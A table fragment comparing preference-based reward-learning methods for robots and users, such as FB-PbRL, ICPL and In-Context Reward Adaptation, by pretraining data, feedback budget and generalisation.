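| FB-PbRL | Unlabelled recordings, 5 million steps per robot in the main tests | Task vector, representations and policy | Recordings only | 100 to 2,000 segment preferences | New goals for the same robot |
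| Meta-learned reward model (Hejna and Sadigh) | 1.5 million synthetic segment labels for Meta-World | Reward model, plus a policy trained from scratch | Repeated practice | 36 to 2,500 segment preferences | Different tasks for one arm; new goals or speeds for other robots |
| ICPL | The language model's own pretraining | Policies trained from scratch; language model unchanged | Repeated practice and source code | 49 video comparisons | Nine tasks across several robots, plus a human-like jump |
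| Preference Pretrained Transformer | Offline training data | None | One choice at a time | Feedback from one user | New users in a bandit |
| In-Context Reward Adaptation | Other people's choices | None | None | 4 to 16 choices in the food test, with response times | New people choosing between options |
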